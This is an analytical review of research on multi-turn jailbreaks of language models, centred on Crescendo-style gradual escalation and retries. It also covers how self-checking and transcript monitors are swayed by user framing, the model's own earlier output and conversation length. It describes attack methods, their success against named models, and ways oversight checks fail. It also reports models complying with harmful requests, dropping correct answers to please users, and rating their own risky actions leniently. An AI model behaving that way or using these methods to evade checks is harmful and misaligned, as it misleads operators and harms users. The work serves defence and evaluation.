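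Reminders do help, as attention decay would predict. They made attacks less successful in experiments by Nakash and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues. In a test by Anil and colleagues, warnings placed before and after the prompt reduced the success of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. But besides changing attention, a reminder adds a new instruction, and several of these reminders included a specific instruction to look out for an attack.

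### How the model represents harmful text

At each layer, a model turns every token into a list of numbers called its representation, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B. Researchers can often detect from these numbers, using a simple classifier, whether the text is part of a harmful exchange. Perhaps a gradual attack works because the model's representation of the harmful text comes to resemble that of harmless text, and so doesn't trigger a refusal.

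*A Representation Engineering Perspective* tested this with five successful Crescendo conversations on two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with ordinary safety training and one with circuit breakers. The researchers trained classifiers on single-turn exchanges, and these classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then gave the models the same final harmful reply several times, changing only how much of the conversation came before it. The first version included only the last user message, the next included the last two turns, and so on.

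As the history grew, the classifiers generally labelled fewer tokens of the reply as harmful. The largest drop usually came when the researchers added the second turn, though one of the five conversations did not follow this pattern. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same content, the share labelled harmful rose sharply. This helps explain why circuit breakers, which activate when representations look harmful, did poorly against Crescendo.

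The researchers controlled the history, so the experiment shows that history changes the representation, but not that the changed representation makes the model comply. They trained the classifiers only on single-turn exchanges, so the classifiers may have been detecting some other difference between long and short conversations.

Tang and colleagues compared representations of requests, rather than replies, in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same verb and format and a similar length, so these features wouldn't separate the two groups. The attack's requests were closer to the harmless group than the original harmful requests were, and each additional turn of history moved them slightly closer. The attack also rewords its requests, which could account for part of the difference. Their plot reduces each representation to two dimensions,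 which can leave out most of the information. In a similar plot for the ordinary version of Llama 3 8B, two dimensions captured 6.7% of the variation.

Lu and colleagues report that Arditi and others changed how often models refused by removing a single direction from the models' activations. This is separate evidence that representations can control refusals, and together with the Crescendo experiment it makes the explanation plausible. To test the explanation directly, researchers could restore the harmful-looking representation in the middle of a successful attack and check whether the model then refused.

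### Drift from the assistant character

Lu and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. Then they subtracted the average across all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how close the model is to its usual character.

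The researchers then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was trying to jailbreak them.

This drift comes only partly from accumulation. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position during its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, although the user's messages themselves responded to the earlier conversation. Ordinary questions could also bring the assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B began by playing an insider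 trader and gave unethical advice. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the model refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

To test whether the character affects safety, Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign the model a harmful role. The model gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the role. Steering the activations toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful replies, while steering away from it increased them slightly.

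They also developed a milder intervention called activation capping, which acts only when the model has drifted too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies to the role prompts by nearly 60% on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers also replayed the user messages from a few long conversations. Qwen encouraged a troubled user to withdraw from other people when it ran without the cap, but suggested talking to them when the cap was applied.

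Changing the activations changed the replies, which is better evidence of a cause than the attention study's. But the large test used roles assigned at the start, and the long conversations were individual cases. Distance from the assistant doesn't determine how harmful a character is. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful replies.

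Drift from the assistant character explains role-play and emotional conversations better than it explains many business cases. Practical questions and requests for explanations, which make up much of a Crescendo attack, are messages of a kind that kept models in character. The shop's agent could refund the $400 while remaining polite and helpful throughout, and a monitor that measured only drift would not detect the problem.

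### Why developers cannot simply remove the effect

An agent that ignored earlier turns would be of little use. It could not tell what "the second one" referred to, and customers would have to repeat their order number in every message. A useful agent also has to change its answer when it learns something relevant. If a customer explains in the third message that they reported the fault on day 12 and the shop told them to wait, it may be right to pass a refund request on day 74 to staff instead of refusing it. If the customer had made up this account, the model would see the same text.

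Developers could prevent many-shot attacks by shortening the context window, but Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) rejected this because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. A shorter window also wouldn't stop an attack that takes only a few turns.

More selective changes are possible. After Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model to resist harmful examples, it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. It also did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples, labeling each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. But it did worse in ordinary long conversations, where two judge models preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the retrained model's 18% to 22%. The retrained model's replies were appropriate but had lost some of the original's explanatory style. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on a larger and more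 varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce this loss.

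## How much of the effect comes from the conversation itself

A conversation lets an attacker build up a history that the agent reads, and it also gives the attacker extra tries, with each reply showing what to change next. A fresh-context check keeps the history from the checker but doesn't limit the number of tries. If multi-turn attacks worked only because they make more attempts, an operator would gain more by limiting retries than by changing what the checker reads.

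### The same last message with and without a history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, sent the same last message to seven models twice, once at the end of a five-message conversation and once alone. They used GPT-5 to write 1,500 scripts from two templates. In 1,000 of them, the user asks ordinary factual questions about a crime, claims to work in a profession that might study it, and finally asks how someone could get away with it. In the other 500, the user claims to be confused by an offensive opinion and then asks for a first-person defence of it. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied, so neither adapting to refusals nor retrying can explain a difference between the two conditions.

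| Model | Illegal activities, with history | Last message alone | Offensive content, with history | Last message alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
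| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, the conversation history made most of the OpenAI models much more likely to comply. GPT-4o mini almost never complied when given the last message alone, but complied a third of the time after the full conversation. GPT-4o's rate more than doubled. GPT-5 Nano's increase was small enough to be chance. With the history, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, became slightly more likely to comply, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly less likely. Google's service blocked some requests before the model wrote anything, and Kumarappan and Mujoo counted these as refusals, so Gemini's result may partly reflect a separate filter. The test included only one model each from Anthropic and Google, so it is weak evidence about those companies' other models.

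The results on offensive content deserve less weight because the judge was lenient. It was told to count a reply as a success if it contained quotation marks or any useful elaboration. One GPT-5 reply counted as a success was a mild defence of edgy comedy, which the model introduced as fictional and not an endorsement. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 98.0% of a sample, but the reviewers used the same rules, so their agreement can't show that the rules were sound. Even with this lenient scoring, the history made GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini less likely to comply. While developing their scripts, Kumarappan and Mujoo also noticed more refusals when the sensitive topic was mentioned more often, so a history can make a model more cautious as well as more compliant.

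The last message included the user's excuse in both conditions, so the "alone" columns show how models respond to a single-message jailbreak. A plain request might have succeeded less often. The comparison isolates what the four earlier exchanges added to a request that already came with an excuse. Those exchanges were on topic, built toward the request, and made the input longer, and the comparison doesn't show which of these features mattered.

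### Escalating compared with asking again

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of its length. They compared three ways of making the same 100 harmful requests: asking directly, repeating the request with slight rewording for up to ten tries, and using the gradual Foot-In-The-Door attack for up to ten turns. The same judge was used for all three.

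On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and escalation 71%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%. The other two models, an earlier Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, complied with direct requests much more often. On these models too, repetition added only 2 or 3 percentage points, while escalation more than doubled the direct request's success rate on Llama 3 and nearly doubled it on DeepSeek-V3.

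This looks like strong evidence that content matters more than persistence, but repetition should have helped more than it did. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If ten tries were independent and each had a 12% chance of success on every request, at least one would succeed for 72% of requests, almost exactly the rate escalation achieved on GPT-4o. With a 5% chance, the figure would be 40%, close to escalation's 44% on Llama 3.3. Repetition fell far short of both predictions, so either the tries weren't independent or the chance of success varied between requests.

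There are two likely reasons. The models may have answered a few of the 100 requests nearly every time and the rest almost never, in which case more tries would achieve little and the escalation did add something. Or earlier refusals may have reduced the attacker's chances. The repeated requests were all in one conversation, so the model reread its own refusals before each new try, which probably made another refusal more likely. An attacker could avoid this by opening a new conversation each time. Li and colleagues did not test ten direct requests in ten new conversations, which would settle the question.

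Retrying an attack in a new conversation can greatly increase its chance of success. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MultiBreak* by replaying the same user messages up to ten times, using several collections of scripted multi-turn attacks. With an older collection called RedQueen, the share of scripts that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 38.3% on one try to 89.0% within ten. Because the messages stayed the same, the whole increase came from randomness in the model's replies.

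Repeated attempts are a separate threat to the coffee-machine shop. Suppose the agent wrongly grants a late refund in 5% of chats by chance. A customer who opens ten new chats then has a 40% chance of getting the refund without manipulating the agent. A checker in front of the refund tool could still prevent this, as could a limit on how often a customer may ask about the same order.

The choice of judge also affects the comparison of escalation with repetition. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, most of Foot-In-The-Door's successes disappeared when three judges had to agree. Li and colleagues used a single judge and counted a success if any reply in the conversation scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. They applied this standard to all three approaches, but a gradual attack may produce more replies that come close to the goal without meeting it. Some of the difference between 18% and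 71% could come from counting those replies as successes.

### Whether the order of the messages matters

If escalation works because each step prepares the next, shuffling the steps should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this on seven open models with a different attack, which asks a series of preparatory questions before a final harmful request. They compared three versions with the same number of turns, using questions labeled by how harmful they were. The questions became steadily more harmful in the first version, came in random order in the second, and all stayed mild in the third. There were 50 final requests, so each one accounts for 2 percentage points.

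| Model | Increasingly harmful | Random order | Mild throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 24% | 96% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 48% | 46% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 60% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 66% | 48% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Order made no difference on Mistral and changed the result by only three requests on Qwen2 and Gemma 2. It made a large difference on Llama 3 and on the two Vicuna models, which are fine-tuned versions of an early Llama. The rising order tied with the random order on Mistral and with the mild questions on both Vicunas, although Li and colleagues conclude that it worked best on every model. A harmless lead-in was therefore enough for the Vicunas, and a harmful question in the wrong place probably made them more likely to refuse. Escalation itself helped most clearly on Llama 3.

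The smaller differences in the table may not mean much. In a further experiment with the same models and final requests, Li and colleagues again used questions that became harmful at an even pace, and the attack succeeded 96% of the time on ChatGLM and 68% on Llama 3, compared with 74% and 82% in the table. When they varied the pace on Llama 3, the attack succeeded 96% of the time if the largest jump in harmfulness came at the last step, but only 20% if the same jump came one step earlier. Either the model is extremely sensitive to timing or results from 50 requests vary a lot between runs.

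Attackers also benefit from reading the replies. Li and colleagues compared three versions of X-Teaming, each limited to seven turns and the same number of retries. On GPT-4o, an attacker with one fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time. Choosing among several plans by score raised this to 64%, and letting a language model read the conversation and choose the next plan raised it to 82%. On the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash, the rates were 27%, 34% and 47%. The more flexible attackers also had more plans to choose from, so not all of the gain came from reading replies.

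This advantage doesn't depend on the earlier conversation influencing the agent. An attacker could use the replies to improve a single message and then send it in a new conversation, as the tree-search attack on Anthropic's models did.

### Conversations rewritten as one prompt

Early evidence that conversation makes jailbreaks more effective came from human attackers. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and others published Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a collection of 537 successful jailbreak conversations by professional red-teamers. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that these attackers succeeded 70.4% of the time against a defence called Cygnet, while three automated single-message attacks never succeeded. But the red-teamers were people as well as having more turns, so the comparison can't show how much of their success came from the turns.

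Ha and colleagues tested this by rewriting all 537 conversations as single prompts. They put the user's messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a short piece of Python code, and asked the model to respond to each in order. The prompts kept the wording of every user message but left out the agent's replies. They were about 1,100 tokens long, compared with about 2,700 for the original conversations.

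The single prompts did about as well as the conversations. On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time, the bulleted lists 81.4%, the numbered lists 68.2% and the code 85.8%. On Llama 3 70B, the conversations succeeded 67.0% of the time and all three single-prompt formats did worse, at 59.2% to 63.1%. Across four models and three formats, switching to a single prompt raised the success rate in six cases and lowered it in six, with an average gain of about 2 percentage points.

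Ha and colleagues emphasize a larger gain of up to 17.5 points, but they calculated it by taking the best result from the three formats for each conversation. This gave the single prompt three tries and the conversation only one. The single prompts also produced a smaller share of replies with the maximum harmfulness score in ten of the twelve comparisons.

These results make it unlikely that most of the MHJ attacks depend on the agent's own replies or on the division into turns. This fits the earlier finding that Crescendo conversations generally still worked when researchers pasted them into one message. There were exceptions, such as telling the model to continue from its refusal, which seemed to need a real dialogue. The red-teamers had also written their messages while talking to a model, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have found equally good single prompts without the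 conversations.

The format does matter in individual cases. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, a 2024 study of attacks that disguise words with ciphers, found that prompts with the same content could produce different outcomes depending on how the attacker arranged them. It also warns that protection against single-turn attacks doesn't guarantee protection against multi-turn ones, or the reverse. An average difference near zero, like the one for MHJ, can therefore hide many requests that succeed in only one of the two forms.

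Song and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about multi-turn attacks. Their own collection, MultiBreak, has 10,389 scripts of two to six messages. These scripts succeeded more often than single messages that another attack program wrote for the same goals, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts did up to 44.8 points better.

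Much of this gap may come from selection. To build MultiBreak, Song and colleagues trained models to write attacks and kept new ones only if they succeeded in at least 75% of trials on a set of open models. The single messages were compared with scripts that had already passed this test. Looking only at the categories where single messages did worst also makes the largest gain look bigger.

In a smaller test with 50 unfamiliar goals, scripted conversations had a modest advantage over direct requests. Three open models complied with 8% to 14% of direct requests and 15% to 21% of newly written scripts of two to six messages. Scripts of seven to ten messages did slightly better than the shorter ones on two models and worse on the third.

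### How budgets and judges change the ranking of attacks

Zhang and colleagues found that the budget and the judge also changed which attacks looked strongest. They first ran five multi-turn attacks, each with its usual generous budget and judge. They then limited every attack to ten interactions with no restarts, and counted a success only when three judges agreed.

| Attack | GPT-4o, own budget and judge | GPT-4o, same limits and three judges | GPT-5, own budget and judge | GPT-5, same limits and three judges |
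|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first on GPT-4o, and from last to second on GPT-5. Chain of Attack, which plans its messages in advance and backtracks when replies move away from its goal, lost its lead on both models. It had seemed to succeed against GPT-5 on four goals out of five, but succeeded on only about one in nine under the stricter conditions.

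Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of using extra attempts. One attacker used a new strategy for each run, with its own persona and plan. The other used Crescendo's fixed strategy every time and relied on random sampling to vary the messages. After 15 runs, the two had succeeded on a similar number of goals, and most of the fixed strategy's successes came in the first few runs.

None of this tests whether a conversation works better than a single message, because all five attacks are conversations.

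### How the findings fit together

The results seem to conflict partly because the experiments removed different things. Kumarappan and Mujoo removed the earlier messages and replies, and most of the OpenAI models then complied much less often with requests about illegal activities. Ha and colleagues removed the replies and the separate turns but kept everything the user had said, and the attacks worked about as well as before. Both results make sense if the attacks depend more on the preparatory text than on its arrangement as a dialogue.

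On this reading, conversation adds something beyond extra attempts, at least on some models. The best estimate comes from sending the same last message with and without the conversation history, and with no retries. The history added 12 to 33 points on four of the five OpenAI models and almost nothing on the other three models tested. The jump from 18% to 71% on GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because the repeated requests were sent with the earlier refusals still in context and a single judge decided which responses counted as successes. But both problems would have to be large to explain the whole difference.

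The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. In the ordering experiment, the attack worked on some models only after a careful build-up, on others after just a harmless lead-in, and on Mistral whatever the order. A company can't assume that a result for one model applies to its own agent, or to that agent's next version.

This matters when a checker reads the transcript. If an attack depended on the agent having taken part in the dialogue, a separate model could read the transcript safely. But if most of the effect comes from the words themselves, the transcript exposes the checker to the same persuasive material, even though it never spoke to the user.

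All of these tests use requests for harmful content, so they don't measure how much the conversation history helps a customer get around a refund limit. But retries clearly helped customers in the simulated airline, even those who simply asked for something forbidden.

### How exposed recent models are

Automated multi-turn attacks still worked on many models released in late 2025 and early 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models with CrescendoX, an attack they built from parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming, using a fixed budget and one judge. It succeeded on 86.2% of goals against Gemini 3 Flash, 82.4% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 81.1% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 63.5% against Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was more resistant, at 38.7%.

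Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates, at 24.5% and 18.2%. They were also the two models on which ordinary Crescendo did better than CrescendoX, at 30.8% and 21.4%. X-Teaming, which is newer and more complex than Crescendo, succeeded on only 3.1% of goals with Sonnet and 0.6% with Haiku, so a tester who had tried only X-Teaming would have thought both models almost immune.

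The results for GPT-5 in MultiBreak depend even more on the judge. Song and colleagues built a further set of 880 attacks and found a success rate of 32.4% when the safety model Llama Guard was the judge and 54.9% when GPT-4o mini was. For CoSafe, an older collection of multi-turn attacks, the rates with the same two judges were 0.6% and 51.9%. These figures don't show whether the CoSafe attacks almost never work on GPT-5 or work about half the time.

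Which judge agreed more often with human reviewers depended on the model that wrote the replies. On replies from a small DeepSeek model, the reviewers agreed with Llama Guard 77.2% of the time and with the GPT judge 13.4%. But Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the DeepSeek replies that the reviewers considered harmless. On replies from GPT-4.1 mini, they agreed with the GPT judge 91.3% of the time and with Llama Guard 79.2%.

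Tests by Cisco, the networking and security company, suggest that the problem persisted in mid-2026. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. No model resisted completely, and the success rate reached 88%. That figure measures how vulnerable the models are to multi-turn attacks, but finding out how much the conversation contributed would require making the same requests in single messages, with the same number of tries.

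Defences that work against prepared scripts may fail against an attacker who adapts. Song and colleagues tested NBF, a filter that tracks a dialogue to stop it from moving toward unsafe replies. It reduced the success rate of MultiBreak's fixed scripts on GPT-4.1 mini from 71.0% to 19.4%. When Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of filter to protect GPT-4o from CrescendoX, the attack still succeeded on 81.1% of goals, compared with 84.3% without the filter. The two tests used different models and judges, so the comparison isn't exact. But CrescendoX could reword a message or change course after the filter intervened, while the scripts continued with their next line.

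## Why a checker that shares the conversation is swayed too

Asking an agent to check its own work takes less computation than other checks, because the service can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. Before the shop's agent calls the refund tool, the operator's software can add a message to the conversation asking whether the refund follows the rules. But the model then gives its verdict with everything the customer wrote and its own replies still in its context.

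Three things could distort that verdict. The customer's messages present the refund as fair. The model has already written that the refund is fair, and it may judge its own text leniently. The conversation may also be so long that the 30-day limit, stated once at the start, has little influence. A separate checker that reads the whole conversation isn't judging its own replies, but the customer's framing and the conversation's length can still affect it.

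### The user's framing

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user, whether or not the user is right. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured how much it depends on where the user's argument appears. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and kept those on which another model had answered differently. The tested model was right in about half of these cases. They then showed it the other model's answer and reasoning in two ways. In the first, the user's next message presented them as a challenge to the tested model's answer. In the second, the tested model received the question and both answers in a single prompt and chose the better one.

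The models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it came from the user and 43.6% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. Some of these changes were improvements, so the more useful figure for a checker is how often a model gave up a correct answer. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| How the rival answer arrived | Model adopted it | Model gave up a correct answer |
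|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the model's own answer | 43.6% | 31.1% |
| User's follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| User's follow-up with the answer only, formally worded | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| User asks whether the model is sure and suggests the answer | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| User simply asserts the answer | 84.5% | 75.7% |

All eight models except GPT-4o mini were easier to persuade in conversation than in the side-by-side comparison. The bare assertion, which contained no argument, worked better than a page of reasoning. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, confident tone. But only the formal messages told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session.

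Even the side-by-side judges gave up nearly a third of their correct answers, so taking the argument out of the conversation weakened its effect but didn't eliminate it. A judge can also defer to a stray remark in its context even when it has checked the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could use tools to inspect an agent's work. In one example, an agent had moved a database, and two judges each confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge's context also contained a false note, presented as an expert's preliminary finding. That judge failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is a single case, and the note made the judge too strict, whereas an attacker wants it too lenient. But *Grounded but Not Immune* also cites earlier studies in which appeals to authority raised judges' scores, even when the judges had instructions meant to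 prevent this. A customer who writes that a manager has already approved the refund is making the same kind of appeal.

### The model's own earlier output

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches, emails and other actions for correctness or risk. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the fresh-context version, the action was part of a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn version, it was the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model produced the action and the rating in one reply. Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears as the model's own.

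The clearest numbers come from software. The researchers had a model write patches for real software problems and ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. They then measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using a statistic called AUROC:

AUROC = P(passing patch rated higher than failing patch) + ½ · P(both rated the same)

The probabilities refer to one passing and one failing patch picked at random. Suppose two passing patches get ratings of 9 and 7, and two failing ones get 7 and 3. Of the four possible pairs, the passing patch is rated higher in three and tied in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Perfect separation gives 1, and random ratings give 0.5.

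The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch, the ratings therefore put about 1 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and about 8 and 11 in the other two cases. The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have changed it. These figures come from one coding experiment and are not an average over the ten models. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 gave the ratings.

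In other settings, the researchers had no test results to compare the ratings with, but the ratings still changed. In one test, they hid comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one version, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

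In a fresh context, telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Putting another model's patch in the assistant's turn also produced little or no bias in most of the coding tests. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the patch and the conversation showed it as the model's own reply. In a set of computer-use scenarios, though, ratings shifted even for actions the model had not produced. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently help.

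An operator could easily miss this problem, because a self-check might look excellent when tested on stored examples from another model. In the coding experiment, the AUROC for another model's patches was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats.

Tsui (2025) describes a related effect, the self-correction blind spot, in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui put the same mistake, such as a wrong sum, in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and measured how often the model then reached the right answer.

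Blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the mistake in the model's reply) / (success rate with the mistake in the user's message)

For example, if a model recovers from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning.

This figure probably overstates how lenient a self-check would be, because nobody asked the model to check its reply. It was only continuing the reply and was free to stop. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%, so the models could often find the error once prompted. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Khullar and colleagues found that extra reasoning didn't help, but the two findings are compatible, since a model may learn to catch slips while it writes and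 still rate the finished work too highly.

Tsui inserted these mistakes artificially. When models were given their own natural mistakes in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A new context therefore helps with errors the model can recognize, but there are many it can't.

A model's earlier verdicts can also affect its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgements on code, forum comments and meals. The models judged each item either alone or after a series of earlier judgements, 90% of which had the same answer. On average, the history raised the probability of the more common answer by about five percentage points, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model was uncertain to begin with. Earlier "no" answers had about one and a half times the effect of earlier "yes" answers. The effect is small, and it almost disappears under the least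 favourable assumption about the 7% of replies that Temkit could not read as yes or no. But a checker that screened one refund after another in a single conversation could drift without any customer trying to influence it. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item.

Models readily gave up their own answers in Kim and Khashabi's tests, where the user objected to the answer, but favoured their own output in the self-attribution tests, where the user only asked for a rating. Both effects can appear in one conversation. When the shop's agent first refuses the refund, its own refusal makes it more likely to keep refusing, while the customer's arguments make it more likely to give in. This is one reason an attacker gains by deleting refusals. Once the agent has agreed to the refund, its agreement and the customer's wishes both make it more likely to go ahead, and this is when the operator's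 software would ask it to check itself.

### The length of the conversation

The biases described so far can appear in short conversations. Temkit found the same shift after 5 earlier judgements as after 50, and the position of the one-sided judgements in a 50-turn history made no difference. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in exchanges of only a turn or two, and did not test long ones. These biases therefore seem to depend more on what the earlier messages contain than on how many there are.

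A checker can also miss something simply because the conversation is long, even if it would have caught the same thing in a short one. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors of agent transcripts between 2 and 64 turns long. Two of the models were almost perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short transcripts did not predict this. An operator would therefore have to test a checker that reads whole conversations on ones as long as those its customers have.

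### Whether a fresh review finds more errors

A check can fail by rating an error too leniently or by missing it entirely. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a new session helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted 150 errors, five in each item. The same model then reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

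Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A reviewer that lists everything as an error has high recall but low precision, and one that reports only a single sure error has the reverse.

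| Review | What the reviewer could read | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The item | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Single self-review, same session | The conversation that produced the item | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The item and the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review, same session | The conversation and the first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

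The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later rechecked the records and found that, in one run of the single self-review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced these findings, and so excluded the run. Without it, the fresh session's advantage over a single self-review is 1.5 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). But the fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), although the two were level in the third run.

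Even that comparison changed the language as well as the session. The items and the same-session reviews were in Korean, while the fresh reviews were in English, which could have helped or hurt the fresh reviewer. The experiment also used only one model. A new session looks like the better choice for a second review, but the results don't show that a fresh reviewer finds more errors than a model that reviews its work once in the same conversation. The fresh reviewer still missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors. A new context may therefore correct a lenient verdict without making the model much better at finding mistakes.

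### A new session or a different model

An operator who doesn't trust an agent to check itself could open a new session with the same model or use a different model. The two changes often happen together, so it's hard to tell which one helps.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, varied only the model that reviewed the answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then read each problem and solution, without any earlier conversation, and accepted or rejected the solution. Gemini could revise each rejected solution once. When the reviewer was another copy of Gemini, the number of correct answers rose to 58, an increase that could be due to chance. When the reviewer was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it rose to 64, a statistically significant increase. The difference between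 the two reviewers was not significant (p = 0.238), so the experiment doesn't establish that the outside reviewer led to more correct answers than self-review.

The self-reviewer wrongly rejected 18 of the 52 correct solutions, while gpt-oss-20b wrongly rejected only one. The first model kept its answer after most of the self-reviewer's wrong rejections, but it acted on three of them, and each time it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The model was therefore too harsh on its own work here rather than too lenient. This fits the results of Khullar and colleagues, who found leniency mainly when the action appeared in the model's own turn.

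Not every outside model helps. Tanveer also tried Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, and it changed none of the final answers.

In a later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song reused the 30 items and compared fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 with reviews by models from OpenAI and Google. The score of the strongest outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, did not differ significantly from that of the fresh session of the original model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than the same-model reviews.

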